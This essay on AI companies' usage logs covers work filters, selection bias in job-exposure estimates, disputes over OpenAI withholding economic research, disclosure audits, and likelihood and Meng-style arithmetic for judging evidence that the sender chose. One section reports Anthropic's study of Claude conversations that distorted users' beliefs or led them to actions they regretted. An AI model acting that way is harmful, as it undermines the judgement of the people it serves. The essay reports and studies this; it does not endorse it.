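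The AI Observatory applied the Economic Index's work filter to its own 24,521 conversations. The filter removed about 48% of them, and the removed conversations differed from the rest in how much harassment and sexual content they contained.

Removing conversations can greatly change a published figure. Suppose harassment occurred in 2% of the removed conversations and 0.5% of those that remained. The rate for the whole collection would be about 1.2%, but the filtered data would show only 0.5%. The same could happen with any behaviour that people mostly keep for their private chats, such as companionship. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of the stories people write with chatbots, criticises recent company reports for not mentioning erotic content at all.

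In Anthropic's defence, it built the filter to answer a question about work. Including chats about break-ups would give a worse answer to someone who wants to know which occupations use Claude. The objection also applies less to the newer editions, because since January 2026 Anthropic has sorted conversations into work, personal use and coursework. The June edition covers the personal ones at length. It would be a mistake to present a percentage from the filtered data as a fact about everything people do with Claude.

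The Observatory's collection isn't representative either. Guo reports that it combines seven datasets from earlier research, with 85,633 exchanges between a user and a model. That is about 470 conversations for each of its 52 models, all from people whom researchers happened to reach and who agreed to share them. Some public datasets attract users who want to test a model's limits. When Tamkin and colleagues ran their system on one of these, they found a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. If the Observatory's sources attract similar users, the filter would remove less than 48% of ordinary traffic, and the conversations it removed would be different too.

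The Observatory's test is good evidence that a work filter can change the harm that a usage report shows, though it is weak evidence of how large the change is for Claude. Anthropic could measure that by running the comparison on its own logs. The Observatory may be more useful in the long run for comparing products, since its data cover models from several companies. Shayne Longpre, who led the project with Reuel, says that "no single company report tells the whole story".

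### The same regression with different logs

Economists have begun to use these logs to study how AI affects jobs. They give each occupation an exposure score, which measures how much of its work AI can do or help with, and test whether employment has fallen more in occupations with higher scores. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) examined whether the result depends on whose logs are used to calculate the scores.

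Dividing an occupation's share of a platform's conversations by its share of the country's jobs gives a ratio that equals 1 when the two shares match. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer Claude conversations but 3.4% of American jobs, a ratio of about 9.4. They account for 52% of enterprise conversations, a ratio of about 15. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but account for 0.7% of conversations, a ratio of 0.08. Anthropic matches conversations to occupations by their content and can't be sure what job the user has, so a retired teacher who builds a website for her choir with Claude adds to the figure for computer occupations.

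Yin and Ogut's model of the problem can be written in one line:

measured exposure = ratio × true exposure + task selection + noise

Even without noise or task selection, which occurs when people bring only some parts of their job to a chatbot, differences in who uses the platform can distort exposure scores. Two occupations in which AI could do exactly half the work both have a true exposure of 0.5. If one is twice as common on the platform as in the workforce and the other is half as common, their measured scores are 1.0 and 0.25. An economist would take the first to be four times as exposed as the second. Collecting more conversations from the same platform would only make the wrong scores more precise.

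Yin and Ogut built ten exposure scores from Claude's and Microsoft Copilot's data and ran the same regression with each, using 13.1 million yearly records of American workers from 2015 to 2024. Higher exposure was associated with lower employment after 2022 for all ten scores, but the largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points using the earliest release of consumer Claude data, and 0.22 points using the latest.

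Yin and Ogut also compared Claude's consumer and enterprise logs from the same dates. The estimates were negative with the consumer logs and positive with the enterprise logs each time. The model, the classifier and the list of tasks were the same, so they attribute the difference to who was using Claude.

The positive enterprise estimates were not statistically significant, so the data don't show that AI raised employment in any group of occupations. But an economist using one set of logs would have reported job losses, while an economist using the other would have reported nothing clear. A test of whether the ten employment estimates differed by more than chance fell just short of significance, though the differences were significant for wages and for the share of people in the labour force. Five of the ten scores could be matched to only 65.9% of the records, so the sample was not quite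 the same throughout. This mismatch doesn't affect the comparison between the earliest and latest consumer releases, where the estimate still nearly doubled.

Part of the change between releases may come from Anthropic's product launches. Claude Code arrived in March 2025, and the computer and mathematical share of conversations rose from 28% in the first release to 36% in the third, then fell to 32% in the fifth. Between the first release and the fifth, 42% of occupations moved into a different quarter of the exposure ranking. A newspaper could easily report such a move as AI spreading into a profession, when it might only mean that Anthropic had launched a product that people in that profession liked.

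Yin and Ogut correct the scores by reweighting them so that each occupation counts according to its share of jobs instead of its share of chats. For the score built on Anthropic's data, this shrank the employment estimate by 93% and left it indistinguishable from zero. For Copilot, whose users are closer to the overall workforce, the estimate shrank by 42% and remained statistically significant.

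Reweighting also changed which occupations ranked as most exposed, from statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. Yin and Ogut calculate that if a government divided a $10 billion retraining fund according to the original ranking, 39% of the money would go to occupations that the reweighted ranking doesn't identify as exposed.

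But the reweighted estimate isn't necessarily the right one. Programmers may be overrepresented on Claude partly because AI does more of their work, and in that case dividing by the ratio removes some of the effect economists want to measure. The correction also can't account for task selection, because no survey records workers' daily tasks in enough detail. Yin and Ogut therefore treat the original and reweighted estimates as the ends of a range that contains the true effect, assuming that both kinds of selection bias the estimate in the same direction. For Anthropic's data, that range runs from a noticeable loss of jobs to almost none.

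A survey can include people who don't use a particular platform. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of American workers how they use AI in their jobs. One of them, David Deming, also co-wrote OpenAI's paper on ChatGPT. They found that measures based on chat logs tend to put too many conversations into generic activities. Over 15% of OpenAI's chats were matched to the task of editing written materials, though only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that include it. The most common 5% of tasks accounted for 19% of AI use in the survey, compared with 57% in the chat data. Workers' memories are unreliable too, as METR's trial showed, but people are likely to know whether they used AI to edit a document or to write a lesson plan.

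### People and events outside the log

Logs show what current users do, and when, better than surveys do. Anthropic found that requests for recipes are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and that people ask for advice about sleep mostly in the hours before dawn. On 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A survey would probably miss these patterns, since few people would remember what time they had asked. The daily data also revealed a weakness in older editions of the Economic Index, each of which used a single week. A week in mid-April would have overstated how often people usually ask Claude about tax.

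About half of American adults don't appear in any chatbot company's logs. The Pew Research Center found that 49% of American adults use chatbots, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026).

People who quit also drop out of the usage data, which is easy to overlook because the logs still contain their early conversations. In its June edition, Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 survey respondents to their use of Claude, excluding anyone with fewer than five sessions in a period of a few weeks. It found that those who handed the most work over to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. This may be right, but people who handed work to Claude, got poor results and went back to doing it themselves would have been among the least likely to meet that threshold. Anthropic concedes that it can't rule out selection entirely.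 The pattern held after it accounted for how long people had been using Claude, which addresses differences between early and late adopters but not the absence of those who left.

The logs also don't record what happens after a chat ends. Anthropic's classifier labelled 93% of conversations in chat and Cowork as producing some output, such as a document or an explanation. This doesn't show whether a tenant sent the letter Claude drafted, or whether the letter persuaded the landlord. Since its January 2026 edition, the Economic Index has included a measure of Claude's success, but Anthropic produces it by asking Claude about the transcript. The measure could easily count a confident wrong answer as a success if the user accepted it with thanks.

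Yin and Ogut add that logs capture AI helping its users more directly than they capture AI replacing workers. If a publisher has Claude translate a manual and stops hiring its usual translator, the log records a translation completed in a few minutes but not the translator's lost work.

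## What do AI developers leave unpublished?

Chat logs don't record a translator's lost job, but a developer could investigate such losses in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each set up a team to measure AI's effects on the economy. The companies decide which of their teams' findings to publish, and people close to OpenAI have accused it of holding back unflattering ones.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

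Citing four unnamed people, WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. The four people said this caution had contributed to at least two departures from the company's economic research team, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

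One of the two was Tom Cunningham, who had co-written OpenAI's paper on how people use ChatGPT. He left in September, and his farewell message reportedly described a tension between rigorous analysis and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. WIRED learned of the message from its sources, and Cunningham declined to comment. He now works at METR, the non-profit that ran the programmer trials.

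OpenAI disputes this account. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, responded to the complaint in an internal message that WIRED obtained. He wrote that his position on hard subjects "is not that we shouldn't talk about them", and argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, unlike a pure research institution, it should build solutions as well as raise problems. Rob Friedlander, a spokesperson, told WIRED that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) quotes Friedlander as saying that the team studies where benefits are emerging and where "societal impacts or disruptions may arise".

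Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, according to WIRED's account in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and runs its political strategy. Economists who work for him might avoid an awkward topic without being told to.

Citing multiple unnamed sources, the journalist Jasmine Sun wrote in The New York Times in spring 2026 that Lehane and his team at OpenAI "appeared to deprioritize" projects that could produce unflattering results (*Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*). The subjects she listed were AI's environmental effects, the gaps in ChatGPT use between men and women and between urban and rural areas, the way ChatGPT guides users' career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts. An unnamed employee who had worked with Lehane told her that he would respond to papers on AI's downsides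 by saying OpenAI wouldn't release anything about a problem "until we have a solution for it".

Lehane spoke to Sun on the record and described his approach differently. He wanted the economists on his team to "inform smart public-policy making" rather than do "niche" academic research, and compared this to preferring applied physics to theoretical physics. Lapowsky reports in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* that another spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said Lehane believes OpenAI needs to be "first to truth and come with solutions". Bourgeois also credited him with pushing to hire Chatterji, who had been chief economist at the Commerce Department under President Biden. Lehane presents himself as a moderate on AI. In Fortune (2026), he rejects both those who promise a life of leisure and the "doomers".

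Saunders notes in *AI Politics 13* that Lehane's reply to Sun explains the choice of subjects and doesn't deny it. But Saunders's claim that Lehane "killed or sidelined" the projects is stronger than what Sun reported. Sun's wording leaves open whether OpenAI's economists finished, began or only proposed any of the five studies. If OpenAI finished a study and shelved it because of the result, that is selective disclosure. A rejected proposal has no result to hide, but a company that rejects the proposals most likely to embarrass it will end up with a similarly flattering record.

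Lehane's explanation is more convincing for some subjects than for others. Long-run forecasts for such a new technology involve a lot of guesswork, and Saunders accepts that researchers could reasonably object to them. But a breakdown of urban and rural use has a practical purpose, since a legislator could use it to decide where to fund training. OpenAI did publish a finding on one of the five subjects. Its 2025 paper on ChatGPT reported that an early gap in use between men and women had narrowed dramatically. Because this was good news, it could have been published under either description of Lehane's approach.

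Sun gives no result from any of the five studies, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what they found or would have found. She did more than 50 interviews over two and a half months, according to *notes on AI, labor, and China*. But probably few people saw these decisions being made, so her sources may overlap with WIRED's. Unhappy former employees are probably also more willing to talk to reporters than contented ones, and the same kind of self-selection affects a developer's survey. Lapowsky's article appeared in Transformer, which discloses that its publisher has received money from the Future of Life Institute. The institute has also funded Encode, a group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring and received a subpoena from the company.

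Anonymity also has an advantage, because Sun found that people in the industry were gloomier about jobs in private than on the record. Staff also have reason to be careful about what they share. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute about sharing information with outside evaluators. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, while they said the work was part of their jobs.

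Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, left in October 2024, partly because he wanted "more freedom to publish". In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he objected that the company reviewed its publications from too many angles, though he also called it an exciting place for many kinds of work. Such reviews can block a paper for reasons unrelated to bad news.

There is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's researchers have had trouble publishing. The claim that the company buried particular damaging findings is much less well supported, because it comes entirely from unnamed people.

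The economic research team still publishes. In November 2026 it released a study of more than 1,800 researchers who had used ChatGPT in a pilot. Those surveyed estimated that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026). Like the figure of 40 to 60 minutes a day, this favourable result depends on users' own estimates.

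### Unfavourable findings that developers did publish

OpenAI has also published unfavorable findings about its own product. In October 2025, about six weeks before WIRED's report, it released estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of emotional attachment, psychosis or mania. According to *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT's responses to mental health concerns*, the release also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show potential signs of planning or intending suicide, which is 1.2 million people based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI claimed that month. On the same user count, the 0.07% estimated to show possible signs of psychosis or mania comes to 560,000 people, rather than the 490,000 given in the *International AI Safety Report*.

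In *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, Windows Central wrote that it believed no AI company of OpenAI's size had released such data before. The article also mistakenly described the 560,000 people as turning to ChatGPT for mental health help. They are people whose conversations show possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever they asked ChatGPT to do.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) opens with the solution. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and says it reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. The unnamed employee's version of Lehane's rule would produce this kind of announcement, with the problem and its solution released together. A company that wanted to help people before making a statement would also announce them together. If the rule exists, a company following it would tend to publish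 problems it can reduce by retraining a model and hold back those it can't fix alone, such as lost jobs.

OpenAI says in a technical addendum that it built the tests published with the announcement around cases that its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A new model would probably score better on those cases even if it were no better overall, because chatbots give different answers to the same message and some of the old failures would not happen again on a second try.

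In January 2026 Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations that users might come to regret. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for ones that risked distorting users' picture of reality, leading them to value judgements that weren't really their own, or prompting them to act against their values. Anthropic gives the example of Claude drafting a confrontational message that the user sends unchanged.

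Severe cases of disempowerment occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though much more often in those about relationships and lifestyle. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives rates of 1 in 1,300 for distorted beliefs about reality and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, that would be about 1,150 and 250. Users initially rated these conversations positively, according to The Decoder, so a developer that only asked users whether a chat was helpful would have missed the problem.

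Sun writes that people who hand their most personal decisions to Claude often regret it later. The published rates count conversations that carried a risk, so they don't show how often users regret these decisions. Regret appears in the logs only if the user comes back and mentions it, as one user did when they told Claude, "You made me do stupid things".

Sun also describes an Anthropic experiment on learning. Junior engineers who relied on AI coding agents didn't finish their tasks much faster, and they understood the work less well when quizzed afterwards. Unlike chat logs, an experiment can show that AI caused the difference. But a quiz about one piece of work doesn't measure how a year of working this way affects an engineer's skills.

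Both studies reflect badly on Anthropic's own products, but some bad news about AI helps the company. Findings that AI is powerful and risky fit what Anthropic already says in public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted that half of entry-level white-collar jobs may disappear by 2030, and the company wants governments to regulate AI. eWeek reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to gain influence over regulators. A better test of its openness would be whether it publishes a study showing that Claude harms users more than a rival's chatbot does, or that a safeguard it advertises doesn't work.

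Anthropic doesn't release everything either. Saunders mentions an internal employee survey that leaked in April 2026. Mrinank Sharma, first author of *Who's in Charge?*, has since left the company. Lapowsky quotes his farewell message, in which he wrote that he had often seen people struggle to act on their values. That sentence doesn't mention publishing, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic withheld research, though many readers would have taken it that way if an OpenAI economist had written it.

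These publications show that AI developers sometimes release bad news, but they reveal much less about what else the developers know. OpenAI's mental health estimates also came from its safety work, so they aren't evidence against a complaint about how the company treats its economists.

### What the audits found

Several groups have searched developers' publications systematically for gaps. Reuel, who helped build the AI Observatory, led the largest of these efforts. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers had issued when they released their models, along with 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely third-party. They scored how much detail each report gave on seven subjects:

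- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

A report scored 0 on a subject if it did not mention it, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

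How the researchers found their sources probably accounts for part of that gap. They found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each subject, so a university paper that didn't evaluate privacy would not turn up in the privacy search. But a developer's report stayed in the sample even if it covered none of the seven subjects.

Developers now publish less about some social impacts than they used to. Models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 for reporting on environmental costs, and those released in the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. Different companies released models in each period, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within single companies. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models and only vaguely for its latest. Companies that once published such results can't easily claim that they don't know how to measure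 these impacts. That claim is more believable for content moderators' working conditions, which only about 8% of developers' reports covered and which lack reliable methods of measurement.

Anthropic's average score on environmental costs was 0 and OpenAI's was 0.29, while Meta averaged 2.75 across its models. Sun's sources singled out OpenAI for neglecting research on the environment, but Anthropic's release documents contained even less on the subject.

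Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers. One said that bias is "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies don't want to look bad on the environment, "so they just don't report anything". The interviewees are few and anonymous, but this is some of the most direct testimony that developers leave things out on purpose, and it covers more than one company.

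The study deliberately left out effects that depend on how people use a model, such as changes in employment or trust. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers those effects. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a specific thing that a company could disclose. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Usage data and the economic impact of that usage were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

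The figure fell from 58 to 40, but the two aren't directly comparable because the researchers changed many of the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. AI21 Labs is a clearer example of a company becoming less open. In 2024 it disclosed the computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

The scores also partly reflect how much effort companies put into reporting. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher than the six, including Anthropic, whose information the researchers had to gather themselves. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. IBM's high score shows that it discloses many kinds of information, but a company could score just as high without publishing its most damaging study.

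Partnership on AI, a non-profit that several large technology companies helped found, was more positive than the index in its 2026 review, which drew on more than 150 documents. It judged that the leading organisations had made significant progress in sharing usage information, but rated them only moderate on research into societal impact, reporting incidents and sharing user feedback. The review and the index differ partly because Partnership on AI rated the leaders separately, whereas the index averages all 13 companies.

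Partnership on AI also found that developers warn about risks to entry-level jobs but have published no research on the abuse of workers or on how they source labour. Developers report child sexual abuse material, as American law requires, but the public doesn't know how common other kinds of misuse are. This is consistent with the interviewee's statement that evaluations happen when regulation forces them. The review adds that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly lead companies to share information privately, so a regulator may know some of what the public can't see.

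### Why nobody can calculate a rate of suppression

Outsiders can't calculate what share of its studies an AI developer withholds because of their results, since they don't know how many it began or how many it withheld for that reason. OpenAI's *Research* page lists what the company has published, but no list exists of the studies that OpenAI or any other developer started.

Suppose two developers have each published 20 studies of AI's social impact, and five of each developer's studies are unfavourable. The first began 22 studies and dropped two because the data were poor. The second began 60, withheld 35 because of what they found and dropped five for other reasons. The first has a suppression rate of zero and the second a rate of 58%. Defenders of OpenAI and Anthropic might count the unfavourable studies each company has published, but that count would be the same for these two developers.

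The nearest thing to a public list of a developer's studies may be a research agenda. OpenAI's *A research agenda for assessing the economic impacts of code generation models* (2022) set out plans to study the effects of Codex, the company's early programming model, and invited outside researchers to collaborate. An agenda helps outsiders notice when a company stops discussing a subject. But it describes subjects rather than individual studies, so outsiders can't tell which studies the company finished. Medicine tracks individual studies in trial registries, but AI developers have no equivalent.

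Even with complete access to a company's files, it would be difficult to count the studies it left unpublished. Analysts at an AI company may query its logs every day, and it is hard to say which of their charts count as studies. Companies also abandon research because a result is inconclusive, a privacy lawyer objects or the researcher leaves. And if OpenAI does hold back findings about problems until it has solutions, whoever is counting would have to decide whether a finding published a year late was suppressed.

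An accurate leak can show that a company withheld something, but not how much it withheld. Leaks also depend on which companies' employees talk to reporters and which companies reporters cover. Most of the complaints described here concern OpenAI, whose staff have talked to journalists repeatedly. xAI has had no comparable dispute over its social impact research, which could mean that it withholds nothing or that it does little such research.

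## How should a reader reason from evidence that the sender chose?

Nobody outside an AI company can count the studies it withheld, but a reader can still estimate roughly how much a published one should change their mind. The standard tool is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The reader multiplies their prior odds on the claim by this ratio. For example, a reader who starts at 50% and sees evidence with a ratio of 4 should move to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. If the ratio is 1, the evidence was equally likely either way, and the reader should not change their estimate.

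When the sender chose the evidence, the reader has to ask how likely the sender was to find something like it to publish. Finding an example can be nearly certain even for events that almost never happen.

### Fifty good quotes

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and one in 10,000 has a striking success, such as a correct diagnosis after years of wrong ones. The company then has 100 stories, more than enough for a web page of fifty quotes. If one user in ten had such a success, the company would have 100,000 stories to choose from, but its page could look the same. The fifty quotes are almost equally probable in both cases, so they can't help a reader tell which is true.

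If a company with a million users publishes fifty true success quotes, at least 50 of those users succeeded, which is 0.005%. That rules out the very lowest success rates. If only one user in 100,000 had succeeded, the company would have only about ten true stories to publish. Fifty true successes from a firm with 200 customers show much more, because at least a quarter of its customers must have benefited.

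The same arithmetic applies to a campaign group that asks its followers for stories of harm. If one person in a million suffers a serious harm from a chatbot with a billion users, the group has 1,000 stories to choose from. The stories may still justify action, since a confirmed death can matter a great deal even if such deaths are rare. But fifty such stories can't show whether the harm affects one user in a million or one in a thousand.

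### The best of five studies

Suppose that a study of an AI product has a 0.8 probability of a favourable result if the product is good for people and 0.2 if it isn't. If the developer runs one study and publishes it whatever the result, a favourable result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A reader who gave the product a 50% chance of being good for people should raise that to 80%.

If the developer instead runs five such studies and publishes a favourable one, the result is much weaker evidence. With a good product, the chance of at least one favourable result in five is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 0.9997. With a bad product, it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.672. The ratio of these chances falls to about 1.5, so the reader's confidence that the product is good should rise only to 60%. The published study is the same whether the developer ran one study or five, and an expert who checked its methods carefully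 might find nothing wrong.

| Studies run, with one favourable result published | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the product is good, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 20 | 1.01 | 50% |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of selective reporting in which a team runs three trials of AI and publishes only the one with positive results. A reader who thinks it was the only trial will be 80% confident that the product is good, but would be only 20% confident after seeing all three and counting the other two as unfavourable.

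Usually the reader doesn't know how many studies there were and has to guess. Someone who thinks it equally likely that the developer ran one study or five should end up at about 67%. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, would make the guess easier by asking developers whether they ran an evaluation on earlier versions of a model without reporting it.

These figures assume the studies are independent. If a developer sends the same questionnaire to similar users five times, the results will mostly agree, so picking the best one gains the developer little. But an analyst can get several different results from a single dataset by changing the age group or the definition of a benefit, and a company might count all of that as one study.

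### What silence is worth

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) gave a good reason to think that this kind of selection couldn't last. He imagined a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may withhold it, but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, even when it is low.

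Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but not misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything left out must be very unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything that matters.

By this logic, AI developers would publish all their studies, because readers would assume the worst about any gap. But the argument depends on buyers being able to check what the seller says. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's statistic about its private chat logs is somewhere in between, because it is precise enough to check, but only by someone with access to the logs.

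Buyers must also be able to tell when the seller is holding something back. Milgrom acknowledged that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and suggested that later work could make the number of facts uncertain.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied managers who are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts. If investors can't tell whether a manager has a forecast, a manager with a bad one can keep quiet and pass for a manager who has none. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give an equation for how many will do so, adapted from a 1988 paper by Jung and Kwon. When publishing costs nothing, it becomes:

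q(μ − τ) = (1 − q) × ∫ F(x) dx, taken from the lowest possible value up to τ

Here q is the probability that the seller doesn't know the value, μ is the average value, F(x) is the probability that the value is no higher than x, and τ is the threshold below which informed sellers stay silent. If every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the solution is τ = 100√q / (1 + √q). When 30% of sellers haven't counted their apples, those who have counted fewer than about 35 stay silent. Even if only 1% haven't counted, a seller who has counted fewer than about nine can pass as uninformed by staying silent.

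Suppose readers think that an AI developer has a study like the ones above with probability 0.7, and that it hides unfavourable results. If its product is harmful, the developer stays silent with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86, because it has either no study or an unfavourable one. If the product is good, it stays silent with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. Silence is therefore about twice as likely if the product is harmful, so a reader who started at 50% should raise their probability of harm to about 66%. Publishing the unfavourable study would have raised it to 80%, so the developer still gains by hiding it.

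The gain disappears if readers are certain that the study exists, because they then reach 80% after silence too. If they think the chance is only 0.2, they reach 53%. A developer with something to hide therefore benefits when outsiders don't know what it measures. For emotional dependence on chatbots, 0.7 seems a reasonable or even low estimate of the chance that a study exists, since the large developers hold the logs and have studied the subject before. For lost jobs, which the logs don't record, 0.7 may be too high.

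Companies also have innocent reasons for not publishing. In Bertomeu and colleagues' model, each firm has its own private cost of disclosure, such as helping a competitor or inviting a lawsuit. Suppose the developer above also withheld a third of its favourable results for such reasons. Silence would then be less suspicious, and the reader should move only to 59%. Readers will also suspect developers that really have no study, and those developers can't easily prove that they have none.

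People seem to be less suspicious of withheld information than they should be. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) had people play a game in which a sender could reveal information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. People who read AI companies' research rarely get such feedback, because they seldom learn what the company left out.

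### When the best result still informs

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every fact left out is no better than the weakest one reported. A reader can sensibly assume the same about the quotes left out of a page of customer quotes.

However, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) found in *Strategic Sample Selection* that the highest of several observations can be more informative than a random one. Suppose that five studies each measure how many points an AI tutor adds to pupils' test scores, with random errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest result will overstate the benefit by 11.6 points on average, but it will vary less than a single study's result, with a standard deviation of 6.7 points. A reader who knows that five studies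 took place can subtract 11.6 from the highest result and get a better estimate than from one study published regardless of its result.

Whether selection helps or hurts the reader depends on how the errors are distributed. If small errors are common but a few are huge (an exponential distribution, with the same standard deviation of 10), the best of five results has a standard deviation of about 12 rather than 10, and the reader is worse off even after subtracting the average exaggeration. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that the more results the sender picks from, the better off the reader is with bell-curve errors and the worse off with exponential ones. Claims about time saved with AI probably look more like the exponential case, because a few people report enormous gains. The favourable-or-unfavourable studies in the table lose information for a different reason. After several tries nearly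 every developer has a favourable study to show, and the label doesn't show how favourable the result was.

To correct the AI tutor's result, the reader also needs to know how many studies there were. The reader should subtract nothing if there was one, 11.6 points if there were five and about 25 if there were a hundred. By contrast, examiners for the French *agrégation*, a competitive exam for teaching posts, know how many subjects each candidate had to choose from, because candidates draw a couple at random and choose the one they prefer.

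When the reader can't see how many tries the sender made, Di Tillio and colleagues assume that the reader infers the number from how easy it is for the sender to try again. With usage data, another try takes very little effort, so someone reading a striking statistic from a company's logs should assume that the company could have looked at many others, unless it fixed the question in advance.

### Why 80,000 answers can be worth 28

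Large surveys look safer than single studies because chance errors shrink as the number of answers grows. Errors from self-selection don't. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for how far a sample's average is from the average of the population:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

- ρ measures data quality. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between whether people answer and what they think. If enthusiasts are more likely to answer than critics, ρ is positive.
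- √((1 − f) / f) measures data quantity, where f is the share of the population that answers. It is zero if everyone answers and grows as fewer people do.
- σ measures the difficulty of the problem. It is the standard deviation of opinion in the population. If everyone agreed, σ would be zero and a single answer would be enough.

The formula holds for any sample, however the company gathered it, as long as people's recorded answers are true.

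Suppose a product has 20.5 million users, 60% of whom feel positive about it. The company invites them all to take a survey, and 0.45% of the positive users answer, compared with 0.30% of the rest. Of the roughly 80,000 answers, 55,350 are positive, so the company reports that 69% of users feel positive. In Meng's formula, the fraction of users who answered, f, is 0.0039, which makes the quantity term 15.98. The standard deviation is 0.49. The correlation between feeling positive and answering, ρ, is only 0.0118, which most researchers would dismiss as negligible. Multiplying the three gives an error of 0.092, or about nine percentage points.

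A random sample of about 28 people would typically be wrong by that much. Yet the company could correctly apply the usual formula for the margin of error to its 80,000 answers and publish "69%, ±0.3". Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". If the company sent reminders and doubled both response rates, it would have 160,000 answers and would still report 69%. It would do better to get the two groups to answer at the same rate.

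Meng estimated ρ for supporters of Donald Trump in surveys before the 2016 US election at about −0.005, meaning they were slightly less likely to say so in a survey. At that value, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would have been as accurate as a random sample of about 400. He could estimate ρ only because the election revealed the true share. The answers alone can't reveal it, since they come only from people who answered. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found this bias again in a poll before the 2024 election, even though the pollster had matched its sample to the population. AI companies can't check their surveys in this way, because nobody records what all their users think.

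A reader can at least test how much a guess about self-selection would matter. For any yes-or-no question, the odds in the survey equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two groups' response rates. In the example, the true odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and positive users are 1.5 times as likely to answer, so the survey's odds are 2.25, which is 69%. A reader can also work backwards from Anthropic's interviews, where Claude rated 67% of interviewees' transcripts as positive. If people with positive views were twice as likely to do the interview, the true share among the users Anthropic invited would be about 50%. If people without positive views were 1.5 times as likely, perhaps because they had complaints to make, it would be about 75%.

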